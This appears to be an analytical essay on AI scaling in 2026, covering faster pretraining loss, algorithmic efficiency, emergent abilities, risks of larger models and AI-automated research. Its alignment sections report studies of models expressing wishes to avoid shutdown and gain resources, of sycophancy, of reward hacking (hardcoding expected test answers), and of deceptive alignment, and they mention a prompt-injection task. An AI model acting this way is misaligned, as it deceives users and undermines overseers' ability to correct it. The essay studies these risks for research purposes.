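OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling much faster in early 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the change in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. They fitted the losses with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Getting from GPT-4.5's loss to 0.8 would have taken OpenAI three and a half years at the old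 rate, but takes about six months at the new one.

Pachocki reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. At the recent rate, OpenAI would get from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months. But nobody has shown that a given loss brings a given ability. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

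Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI tested its models only on code, and newer models have trained with more emphasis on code, so they could improve more at predicting code than at everything else. The held-out sample is also small, as OpenAI admits. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can alter the loss per token. That change came in 2024, so it can't explain a bend in 2026.

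Ivanov tested the point about code on his open-weight models. He calculated their losses on code, web text and a mixture of other material, and adjusted for differences in how the models split text into tokens. The three sets of losses were closely correlated, and his result hardly depended on which he used. Ord could still be right about the size of the drop, because OpenAI may have shifted its training towards code more sharply than the open-weight developers did.

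Anthropic's loss curve, which includes three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, makes it less likely that the drop is only an artifact. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the November model has a much lower loss than the earlier ones and is clearly more capable than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. A change in how well models predict code would not easily explain improvements on a broad index.

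If the drop is real, the simplest explanation may be that OpenAI was catching up. In the LessWrong thread *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its pretraining problems, applied everything it had learned in the meantime, and used the large stock of compute it had built up. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, known internally as Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw calls the catch-up explanation the hypothesis to beat and thinks METR should have included it.

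Catching up would produce a flat stretch followed by a steep one even if the underlying rate of progress never changed. The change from 0.91 in March 2023 to 0.76 by November 2026 averages about 0.04 a year, roughly twice METR's earlier rate. If catching up explains the pattern, that average is a better guide to the next few years than 0.156. The fit also uses few models. It leaves out OpenAI's newest internal model, so at most 12 points determine both lines and the date where they meet.

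None of this shows whether bigger runs or better methods produced the improvement. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wanted to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of time, but OpenAI hasn't published one. Outside estimates put GPT-6 Astra's training compute at about 14 times that of GPT-5, which came out 13 months earlier. An increase that large would lower the loss even with no change in methods, so scale very likely contributed. We can't work out its exact share without OpenAI's compute figures.

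### Anthropic's smaller training runs

Anthropic has made the strongest public case that methods now matter more than the size of the training run. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated growth in model capabilities in recent years. The Claude models that stayed below 10^26 FLOP in 2026 included some that advanced the frontier, and public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect and a co-author of the 2020 scaling paper, added that many of these models used far less than 10^26 FLOP.

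Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, took 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If Anthropic had then increased its training compute fivefold a year, in line with the industry trend, it would have passed 10^26 FLOP by about October 2025. Most of its 2026 models stayed below that level, so they used less than three times as much compute as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and probably less still if Epoch AI's estimate is too high. Any larger runs could still have been important, for example by producing models that helped train smaller ones.

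*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week review of Anthropic in which METR examined internal performance data, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason, and attributed most of the current speed-up to AI helping with the research. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models.

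Outsiders can't fully check the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, a pseudonymous writer suggests another explanation, that Anthropic may simply have started large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. Each company's progress on the ECI has roughly doubled in speed once, OpenAI's in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's in late 2025. If the frontier had sped up for two separate reasons, it should now be moving about four times as fast as it did originally, but it isn't.

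This doesn't necessarily contradict METR's finding about compute. A company can move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning without its total growing any faster. If that is what happened, Anthropic's acceleration came from scaling up one stage of training, even though the total compute for each model stayed modest. The acceleration would be temporary, because a company can only make reinforcement learning a large share of its training once.

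### Estimating algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of capability. The simplest way to estimate its growth is to compare the training compute of two equally capable models. GPT-4 scores 126 on the ECI and took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, released 15 months later, scores 125 and took 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, about one seventh as much. By this estimate, algorithmic efficiency grew nearly fivefold per year.

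A single pair of models isn't enough to rely on. The range for GPT-4's compute is wide enough to put the yearly gain anywhere from about twofold to ninefold, and the two capability scores are uncertain as well. With data on many models, researchers can fit a formula such as

capability = a × ln(compute) + b × years

Here a is how much capability rises with compute, and b is how much it rises each year with compute held constant. Each year, a developer can cut compute by a factor of e^(b/a) and still reach the same capability. This factor is the annual growth in algorithmic efficiency.

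The fit needs a measure of capability that works over many years, and most benchmarks are useful for only a short time before models score close to 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise as capability increases relative to difficulty. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Models tested on both an old and a new benchmark make it possible to compare models tested on only one of them. The fit uses no information about compute or release dates, so it doesn't assume that capability depends on either. The ECI is a rescaled version of this capability measure.

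Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, faster than earlier estimates. The training compute of frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. Together, these are equivalent to increasing compute about 30-fold a year with unchanged methods. On a logarithmic scale, 47% of the combined gain comes from additional compute and 53% from better methods.

The split between compute and efficiency depends on how fast each is assumed to grow. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, as in Epoch AI's earlier work, compute would account for 59% of the gain. For a developer whose training compute doubled each year while its efficiency improved sixfold, compute would account for 28%. Kaplan's statement that algorithms dominated at Anthropic is therefore compatible with a roughly even split across the industry.

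"Algorithmic" is also a loose label, because this method counts anything that raises benchmark scores without raising training compute, including better data and longer reasoning at inference. Longer reasoning uses compute too, so some of the sixfold gain comes from scale. A small model can also learn from text that a larger one wrote, in which case its own training compute understates the total used to make it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has denied that any larger model was involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but few developers have been so specific.

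### Why the two are hard to separate

Some methods save a far larger fraction of compute in a large training run than in a small one. Dividing progress between compute and algorithms assumes that this fraction is the same at any scale.

The Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter is an example of an improvement that saves a larger share of compute at larger scale. By the refitted formula, a developer following the rule could have matched Gopher's loss with half the compute. If developers had kept to Gopher's 300 billion tokens as their models grew, a model trained with 100 times Gopher's compute would have had 28 trillion parameters and too little data for its size. A developer following the rule could have matched that model's loss with one fiftieth of its compute.

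| Compute | Loss with 300 billion tokens | Loss with 20 tokens per parameter | Compute saved by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher's | 2.00 | 1.97 or slightly higher | factor of 2 |
| 100 times Gopher's | 1.96 | 1.89 | factor of 50 |

The rule alone lowers the loss by about 0.02, and the compute alone lowers it by 0.04. Together they lower it by 0.11, from the top left of the table to the bottom right, which is nearly twice the sum of the two separate reductions. There is no correct way to divide the extra reduction between the rule and the compute.

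In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the ranking of reinforcement learning recipes changed as compute grew. A developer that can run only small experiments will therefore sometimes choose the wrong method, and it may underestimate an idea that works only at a scale it has never tried.

Pretraining and later training may depend on each other in a similar way. The pretraining improvements of 2026 could make the next round of reinforcement learning more productive, and it is uncertain how much further reinforcement learning could go without them. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) find it plausible that later training alone could turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. If they are right, the most consequential step no longer requires scaling up pretraining, although the later training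 could itself take a great deal of compute.

Even Kaplan, who gives algorithms most of the credit, calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, many of which fail, and the compute those experiments use isn't counted in the training compute of the model that benefits. For a Claude model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, that figure therefore leaves out the compute used to discover how to train it. Once other developers know the method, they can use it without repeating the search. Having a lot of compute is therefore probably more important for reaching a new level of capability first than for reaching it later.

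## Do larger models become more dangerous or harder to align?

People who worry about hyperscaling give three main reasons. The first is that developers can't foresee what a larger model will be able to do. The second is that the general skill that makes a larger model useful may also make it better at hacking, biology or persuasion. The third is that a model that has learned the wrong goals can pursue them more effectively if it is more skilled. Any one of these claims could be true without the others. For example, a model could help a criminal even if its developer had predicted everything it could do.

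### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) argues that developers can predict how far a larger model's loss will fall, but not which particular abilities it will gain. Some of those abilities could be harmful, so a developer may train and release a model without knowing what harm it can do. Reliable scaling laws make this problem worse, because people are more willing to pay for a larger model when they can predict that its loss will fall.

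Some abilities can improve abruptly as models grow. In one example from Ganguli and colleagues, GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit addition problems right, the version with 13 billion got 8%, and the version with 175 billion got 80%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing gives 25%, Gopher scored under 30% at sizes below 6 billion parameters and 60% at 280 billion. Loss can still fall smoothly despite such jumps because it is an average over all kinds of text, and sums are a tiny part of it. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to forecast than a particular day.

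Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extending the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. They collected dozens of cases, including these:

| Ability | Training compute (FLOP) | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | 2.3 × 10^22 | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters |
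| Doing better on maths word problems by reasoning step by step | 1.3 × 10^23 | LaMDA, 68 billion |
| Adding and subtracting numbers of four or five digits | 3.1 × 10^23 | GPT-3, 175 billion |
| Beating chance on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers | 5.0 × 10^23 | Gopher, 280 billion |
| Beating chance on Word in Context, a test of word meanings | 2.5 × 10^24 | PaLM, 540 billion |

The largest models passed all these levels long ago. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra is more than 370 times the highest figure in the table.

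A model's failure on a task can mislead researchers about what it would take to succeed. GPT-3 did no better than chance on the Word in Context benchmark, and its developers suspected the network's design or the way they had trained it. Google's PaLM succeeded with about eight times the compute and without the major redesign they had suggested. But the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, and Wei and colleagues note that better data can lower it. At first, training models to follow instructions seemed to help only at around 68 billion parameters, but other researchers soon made it work in smaller models of a different type.

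### How steady progress can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, and the task counts as solved only if all L steps are right. Then

chance of solving the task ≈ p^L

The formula treats the steps as independent, which is only roughly true. The table applies it to a short task and a long one.

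| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of solving a three-step task | Chance of solving a ten-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 21.6% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 34.3% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 51.2% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 72.9% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 97.0% | 90.4% |

The first column rises almost evenly, but someone who saw only the last column would conclude that the model couldn't do the task and then suddenly learned it. Small tests also exaggerate this apparent jump. On a test of 100 ten-step problems, the model in the top row has about a 91% chance of solving none of them. On 10,000 problems it would solve about ten, so its ability would no longer look like zero.

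Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models doing two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jumps turned into steady improvement. When they used many more test problems, even the smallest models beat chance under the original scoring. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two scoring rules. One requires the answer to match the target exactly, and the other gives full marks if the model rates the right option highest and none otherwise.

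A later case fits this account. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) tested 19 models and found that scores stayed near zero until training compute reached a certain amount, then rose sharply. But one of the tasks ended in a simple division, which hardly counts as an emergent ability. The paper suggests that the pattern arises because errors build up from step to step.

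The explanation is less convincing for multiple-choice questions, where there may be no chain of steps. Schaeffer and colleagues removed some of those jumps by switching to the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer, so lower is better. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that this score can improve when a model has learned nothing about the questions. On a test with four options, a model that always puts 100% on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, and a model that always puts 25% on each option has 0.75. The second score is half the first, but neither model can tell a right answer from a wrong one. The paper also found that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even under continuous measures.

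*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found another kind of jump that better scoring does not remove. When researchers train the same model repeatedly from different random starting points, the results can fall into two clusters, one with the ability and one without it. The clusters remained under a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer. A developer who can afford only one very large run could not tell from a smooth average over many runs which cluster that run will land in.

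A more basic reply to Schaeffer and colleagues is that the damage someone can do with a model usually depends on completing the whole task. A ten-step attack on a computer network fails if step eight goes wrong, so the steep right-hand column of the table describes the danger better than the gentle left-hand one. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes this point about general abilities, and adds that researchers may find the measure that makes progress look smooth only after seeing the jump.

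Measuring each step separately could still give a useful warning. An evaluator who knows the ten steps and measures 80% success on each has reason to expect trouble from the next model, even though the current one completes only about one task in ten.

### Why particular skills remain hard to forecast

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined the 46 tasks from Gadre and colleagues' work on overtraining. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores got worse, changed direction, jumped, showed no trend or were too noisy to interpret.

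Small changes in the experimental setup could also change whether scores followed a predictable trend. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell irregularly in one set of experiments but followed a clean curve in another. BoolQ, a yes-or-no question test, showed no trend in one set of experiments because the models' losses were too close together. These models were small by current standards, and averages over many tasks are easier to predict, but a safety team wants to know about particular skills, which an average can hide.

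Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict partly because they depend on the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and a tempting wrong answer 1%, while a larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The larger model gives the right answer more probability than the small model did, but it gets the question wrong because it now rates the wrong answer as more likely.

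In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues measured how much the scoring method affects predictability, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the model's log-probability for the right answer rose closely with training compute on about 90% of the questions. That share fell to 40% when they compared the right answer with the other options, and fell further when they scored each answer as simply right or wrong. The Brier score did not restore the lost predictability, which is notable because Schaeffer had also led the 2023 paper that relied on it.

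Forecasting task performance had not become routine by 2026. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes reliable prediction as a challenge. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the highest score that models with a given amount of pretraining compute can reach after later training, which may suit safety work better than predicting a typical score.

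Even a good forecast covers only the skills someone has thought to test. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3. Its makers had adapted the model for role-playing, but players found inputs that made it discuss any subject, which in effect gave them access to all of GPT-3. The reply about metrics therefore explains much of the apparent surprise, but it leaves mostly unsolved the practical problem of anticipating what a model can do.

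### Do useful skills bring dangerous ones?

Grey and Segerie (2025) argue in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that more capable systems create larger risks, because scaling improves general skills such as coding and writing, and harmful tasks draw on the same skills. A system that writes better code might write code to copy itself, and one that understands people's preferences might learn to manipulate them. They also argue that AI could let one motivated person do harm that used to take a team of experts, such as designing a pathogen or attacking infrastructure.

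The first part of this argument has wide support. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose listed contributors come from Alibaba and Huawei as well as European safety groups, also concludes that greater capability lowers the barriers to some high-risk activities. Its writing group judges that misuse and crime, false or misleading information, and failures in critical systems have already caused considerable harm. It describes catastrophic risks as potentially far-reaching but says the conditions that could trigger them remain poorly understood.

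How closely useful and harmful skills overlap depends on the field. In hacking they are nearly the same, because defenders and attackers both need to find flaws. Biology requires materials, equipment and practical skill that a language model can't supply, so a high score on written questions is a less reliable guide to what a user could do in a laboratory. Persuasive ability is even harder to infer from general benchmarks, because a maths test, for example, doesn't measure whether a model can change someone's mind.

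If dangerous skills follow general capability, training compute is only a rough guide to them. Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, nearly matched Grok 4 with a tiny fraction of its compute. That comparison doesn't directly measure skill in hacking or biology, and the results from Lourie and colleagues give reason to doubt that every skill improves in step with the average. But the comparison shows that a rule based only on training compute could miss a very capable model.

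The amount of compute used at inference also affects what a model can do. The models in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests were still improving when they reached the token limit, so an evaluator who sets a low limit will underestimate them. Repeated attempts have a similar effect. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* points out that current models can often produce a correct answer to a complex task if they try many times. With a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt, a model has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and more than 99% in 500. This helps an attacker much more when they can see immediately whether an attempt has worked than when each attempt takes weeks in a laboratory.

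The World Internet Conference defines frontier AI by what it can do, without a fixed threshold for parameters or training compute. Its definition also allows the frontier to move when a model gets new tools, permissions or surroundings. Many academic studies hold these constant to isolate the effect of scale, but this can understate what the same model does once someone connects it to a browser and a command line.

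### What changes when researchers vary the size of a model?

Training rewards what a grader can measure, which is rarely exactly what the developer wants. According to the misalignment argument, a model may therefore learn an unintended goal. If scale makes the model better at reaching that goal, it also makes the mismatch more harmful. In the most extreme version of the argument, a superhuman system seizes power because power would help it reach its goal.

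In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2023) looked for early signs that larger models become more dangerous or harder to align. They tested models of seven sizes, from 810 million to 52 billion parameters, and varied the amount of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) from none to 1,000 steps. RLHF trains a model towards answers that people prefer. Language models wrote most of the questions, and paid workers checked samples of them.

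Larger models more often told users what the users already believed, a tendency called sycophancy. Each question followed a short biography of someone with a known view, and the 52-billion-parameter models gave the answer matching that view more than 90% of the time on questions about philosophy and language research. Larger models also more often chose answers that expressed a wish to acquire resources or preserve their goals. More RLHF made models more likely to say they wanted to avoid being shut down.

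Evan Hubinger, a co-author, argued in a forum post with the same title that he and others had earlier identified many of these behaviours as prerequisites for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training to pursue other goals later. He noted that most of the measures rose with both model size and RLHF.

A model may write that it wants wealth because such sentences are common in its training text, and Perez and colleagues warn that its statements don't show that it has any desires. The trend with size also partly reflects competence. Small models answered close to chance, and as size increased, answers usually moved towards those of the largest model. Any firm tendency in the largest model, good or bad, will therefore appear to grow with scale.

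Several traits improved with RLHF. The models agreed less with manipulative or narcissistic statements and with the claim that the ends justify the means, and they became more agreeable and conscientious. Their guesses about whether a nurse or an engineer was a man or a woman also matched the actual share of men and women in each occupation less closely. Size alone had no consistent effect on that kind of bias. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that every aspect of alignment gets worse with scale, but it does show that one round of training can improve some traits while making others worse.

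### Tasks on which bigger models do worse

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks on which larger models did worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that the contest received 99 entries and awarded prizes to 11, after testing them on models trained with roughly 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. No entry met the standard for the two higher prize levels.

Many of the winning tasks are easy for people. In one, the model has to repeat a sentence with a spelling mistake. Small models usually copy the mistake, while larger ones more often correct it, probably because they have learned more firmly what a normal sentence looks like. In another, the model has to give a famous quotation a different ending, but larger models tend to complete the original. McKenzie and colleagues attribute other failures to models imitating faulty reasoning in their training text, solving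 an easier task that resembles the real one, or drawing the wrong lesson from examples in the prompt.

These results matter for alignment because the models were getting better at predicting text, which pretraining rewards, and worse at doing what the user had asked. But many of the trends did not continue at larger scale. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports results for the same 11 tasks on PaLM, whose largest version had about five times the training compute of any model in the original contest.

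| Result with PaLM | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Scores kept falling as the model grew | 4 |
| Scores fell, then rose again | 6 |
| Scores rose throughout | 1 |

The suggested explanation is that a medium-sized model is just capable enough to do the easier task instead of the intended one, while a large model can recognise the intended task. Adding one worked example to the prompt stopped the steady decline with model size on the remaining four tasks. That is good news about scale, but the largest model often still scored close to the smallest, and it still did poorly on some tasks.

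Performance can also improve with model size and then get worse. This happened in the prize task on prompt injection, where the model has to ignore instructions hidden in later input. An evaluator who tested only smaller models would have expected larger ones to resist this attack better.

Larger models still do worse than smaller ones on a small share of problems. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to 405 billion parameters on five benchmarks and found such problems in every one. They made up between 3.9% and 11.3% of each benchmark, and 115 of the 1,485 problems overall. Selecting problems after seeing the results will turn up some by chance, so the true share could be lower.

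### Consistent errors and random ones

A model that reliably pursues the wrong goal is dangerous in a different way from one that fails at random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which kind of failure becomes more common as models improve. They gave models the same question at least 30 times in most experiments and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

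A model's error consists of bias, which stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance, which changes. A model that always picks the same wrong answer has only bias, while one that picks different answers each time has a lot of variance. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error.

Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. Suppose a small model has an error of 0.40, with 0.30 from bias and 0.10 from variance, and a larger model has an error of 0.10, with 0.04 from bias and 0.06 from variance. Incoherence is 25% for the small model and 60% for the larger one.

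The clearest result is that Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and models from the Qwen3 family all became more incoherent as they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions need more reasoning, which could have explained this, so Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were still more incoherent, though about as accurate as the shorter ones.

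Model size had a less regular effect. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, the larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. As network size increased, bias (consistent error) fell faster than variance (inconsistent error). The networks seemed to learn the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

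Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. Accidents can also be catastrophic, but they call for different precautions. For example, averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged. This method works for written questions but helps little once an agent has taken an irreversible action, such as deleting files.

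The study is weaker evidence against misalignment than its conclusion suggests, because nearly all its tasks had a clear right answer. Hägele and colleagues believe the objectives in their tests were not badly specified. If training rewards the wrong thing, they expect the resulting bias to remain as models improve, while the other sources of error shrink towards zero. A very capable model would then make few random mistakes and consistently do what its training had rewarded.

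### Does more reinforcement learning bring reward gaming?

Reward gaming, or reward hacking, means getting a high score in a way the developer did not intend. If a programming task rewards code that passes a set of tests, a model can pass them all by writing the expected answers into the code. Reinforcement learning will strengthen this trick just as it would a proper solution. A more capable model can find more such tricks, but it also needs them less often because it can solve more of the tasks properly.

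Perez and colleagues treat sycophancy as a form of reward gaming, since people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. They found that the preference model, which predicts what human raters will like and supplies the reward during RLHF, favoured sycophantic answers. Yet their models were about as sycophantic after 1,000 steps of RLHF as they were before it.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain this. The researchers tested 13 versions of open models from five families, at stages from the end of pretraining to release, and found two separate behaviours. Every pretrained model already tended to defer to a claim in the prompt, which is close to what Perez and colleagues had measured. The second behaviour, giving up a stated answer when the user objects, was largely absent after pretraining but present in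 every model that had gone through later training.

This is good evidence that later training can teach a model to please users at the expense of accuracy. It does not show that more reinforcement learning steadily makes the problem worse, because Yao and colleagues compared stages of training rather than increasing amounts of one method. Those stages included learning from example answers as well as from preferences.

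Scale can contribute to sycophancy even without reinforcement learning. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) found that sycophancy rose by 19.8% when PaLM models grew from 8 billion to 62 billion parameters, and by another 10.0% at 540 billion. Training the models to follow instructions raised it further. Training them on simple synthetic examples reduced it, so an undesirable trend with size need not be permanent if developers know what to look for.

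Alignment is harder when the grader can't tell a good answer from one that only looks good. A developer can add examples that reward disagreeing with a mistaken user, because someone knows the right answer. But a long research project or a plan for running a company may have no known right answer to check against. More reinforcement learning on such tasks is therefore riskier than the same amount on problems with a reliable check.

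### How much depends on where people use the model?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that risk depends more on deployment and institutions than on a model's capability. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email usually has no information about whether the user will send it to customers or to fraud victims. On this view, email filters, bank checks and the police may prevent more harm than any change to the model, and a more capable model isn't necessarily more dangerous if people limit what it can do.

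The World Internet Conference's account partly supports them, finding that risks arise from tools, business processes and social networks as well as from a model's output. But its evidence also shows that institutions still have much work to do. In a review of 24 countries, fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses, or for restricting what deployed systems are allowed to do.

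Institutions can also respond only to systems they can reach. A company can withdraw a hosted model or limit its permissions, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. A new model may also get wide access to the developer's computers months before customers can use it, when outside institutions have little chance to intervene. In both situations, the model's capability and goals matter more than Narayanan and Kapoor's argument suggests.

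## Does a large stock of compute speed up AI research itself?

A developer with a large stock of compute could make its models more capable without training a bigger one. Its chips can run many copies of an existing model as researchers, along with the experiments those copies design. If the copies find better training methods, the next model will be a better researcher even if its training run is no larger. On this argument, the number of chips a developer controls is a source of risk in itself, and a rule based on the size of single training runs would not address it.

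A developer with a large stock of compute can run a very large number of copies of a model at once. A model with 200 billion active parameters takes about 4 × 10^11 FLOP to write a token. At 10% of peak speed (inference usually reaches a lower share of peak than training does), an H100 writes about 250 tokens a second, enough for five copies writing 50 tokens a second each. With 100,000 H100e, less than a tenth of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, a developer could run half a million copies continuously. Reading long files would lower that number considerably, but it would still be far larger than any developer's research staff.

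Experiments are harder to multiply. If the half a million copies share another million H100e for experiments, each gets two. In a day, two H100e can train a model of about 760 million parameters at the Chinchilla ratio, half the size of the largest model Kaplan and colleagues trained in 2020. Some methods that work at that size fail in a frontier model, so the copies would have far more ideas than they could reliably test.

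### How the loop works

Human or AI researchers think of a change to how the developer trains its models, write the code to test it, and run the test on chips. If the change works, the developer can reach the same capability with less training compute. It then trains a new model with all the improvements it has collected, and that model does more or better research than the last one.

One simple model of the first two steps comes from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses it in this form:

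software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

AI research progresses about 3.5 times as fast with ten times as much labour and the same chips, and ten times as fast if the chips also increase tenfold.

Whether the loop can keep speeding up without more hardware depends on how quickly good ideas get harder to find. Tom Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives a common way to estimate this:

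r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If r is 2, doubling all the research done so far quadruples efficiency. If r is 0.5, it raises efficiency by only 41%.

Suppose AI does all the research, the number of chips stays fixed, and each doubling of efficiency doubles the research those chips can do. Each doubling then takes 2^((1 − r)/r) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes three months.

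| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 1 | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| 2 | 3 months | 2.1 months | 1.5 months | 1.1 months |

If r is above 1, progress accelerates even without new chips, which people call a *software intelligence explosion*. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports that in some economic models of this kind, many years of progress happen in months. If r is below 1, progress continues but slows down.

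The table leaves out experiment compute. If the number of chips for experiments is fixed too, then in Greenblatt's model doubling labour raises the combined input by only 46%, and r has to exceed about 1.8 before the loop accelerates. Better algorithms could bring the threshold back towards 1 by reducing the compute each experiment needs, since a test that needs half the compute can run twice as often, but this doesn't help with tests at the full size of a frontier training run.

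### How developers divide their compute

Developers already use a great deal of compute for research. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, mostly for research and experiments rather than for inference or the final training runs of released models. In 2025, research and training together took roughly half of OpenAI's compute, because serving users required much more than before.

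In September 2026, Anthropic published more recent figures on how much of its AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it allocates compute. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that during one week in July, AI-driven work used about 12% of Anthropic's research and development compute, and safety work used about 6%. These two compute shares cover research only, so they can't be compared directly with OpenAI's half.

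The 12% suggests that Anthropic could expand AI-driven research considerably without buying more chips, but it would have to take the compute from human-directed research or from customers.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence on whether the loop has started. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, without payment from Anthropic. They saw data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and training compute, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future one. They did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

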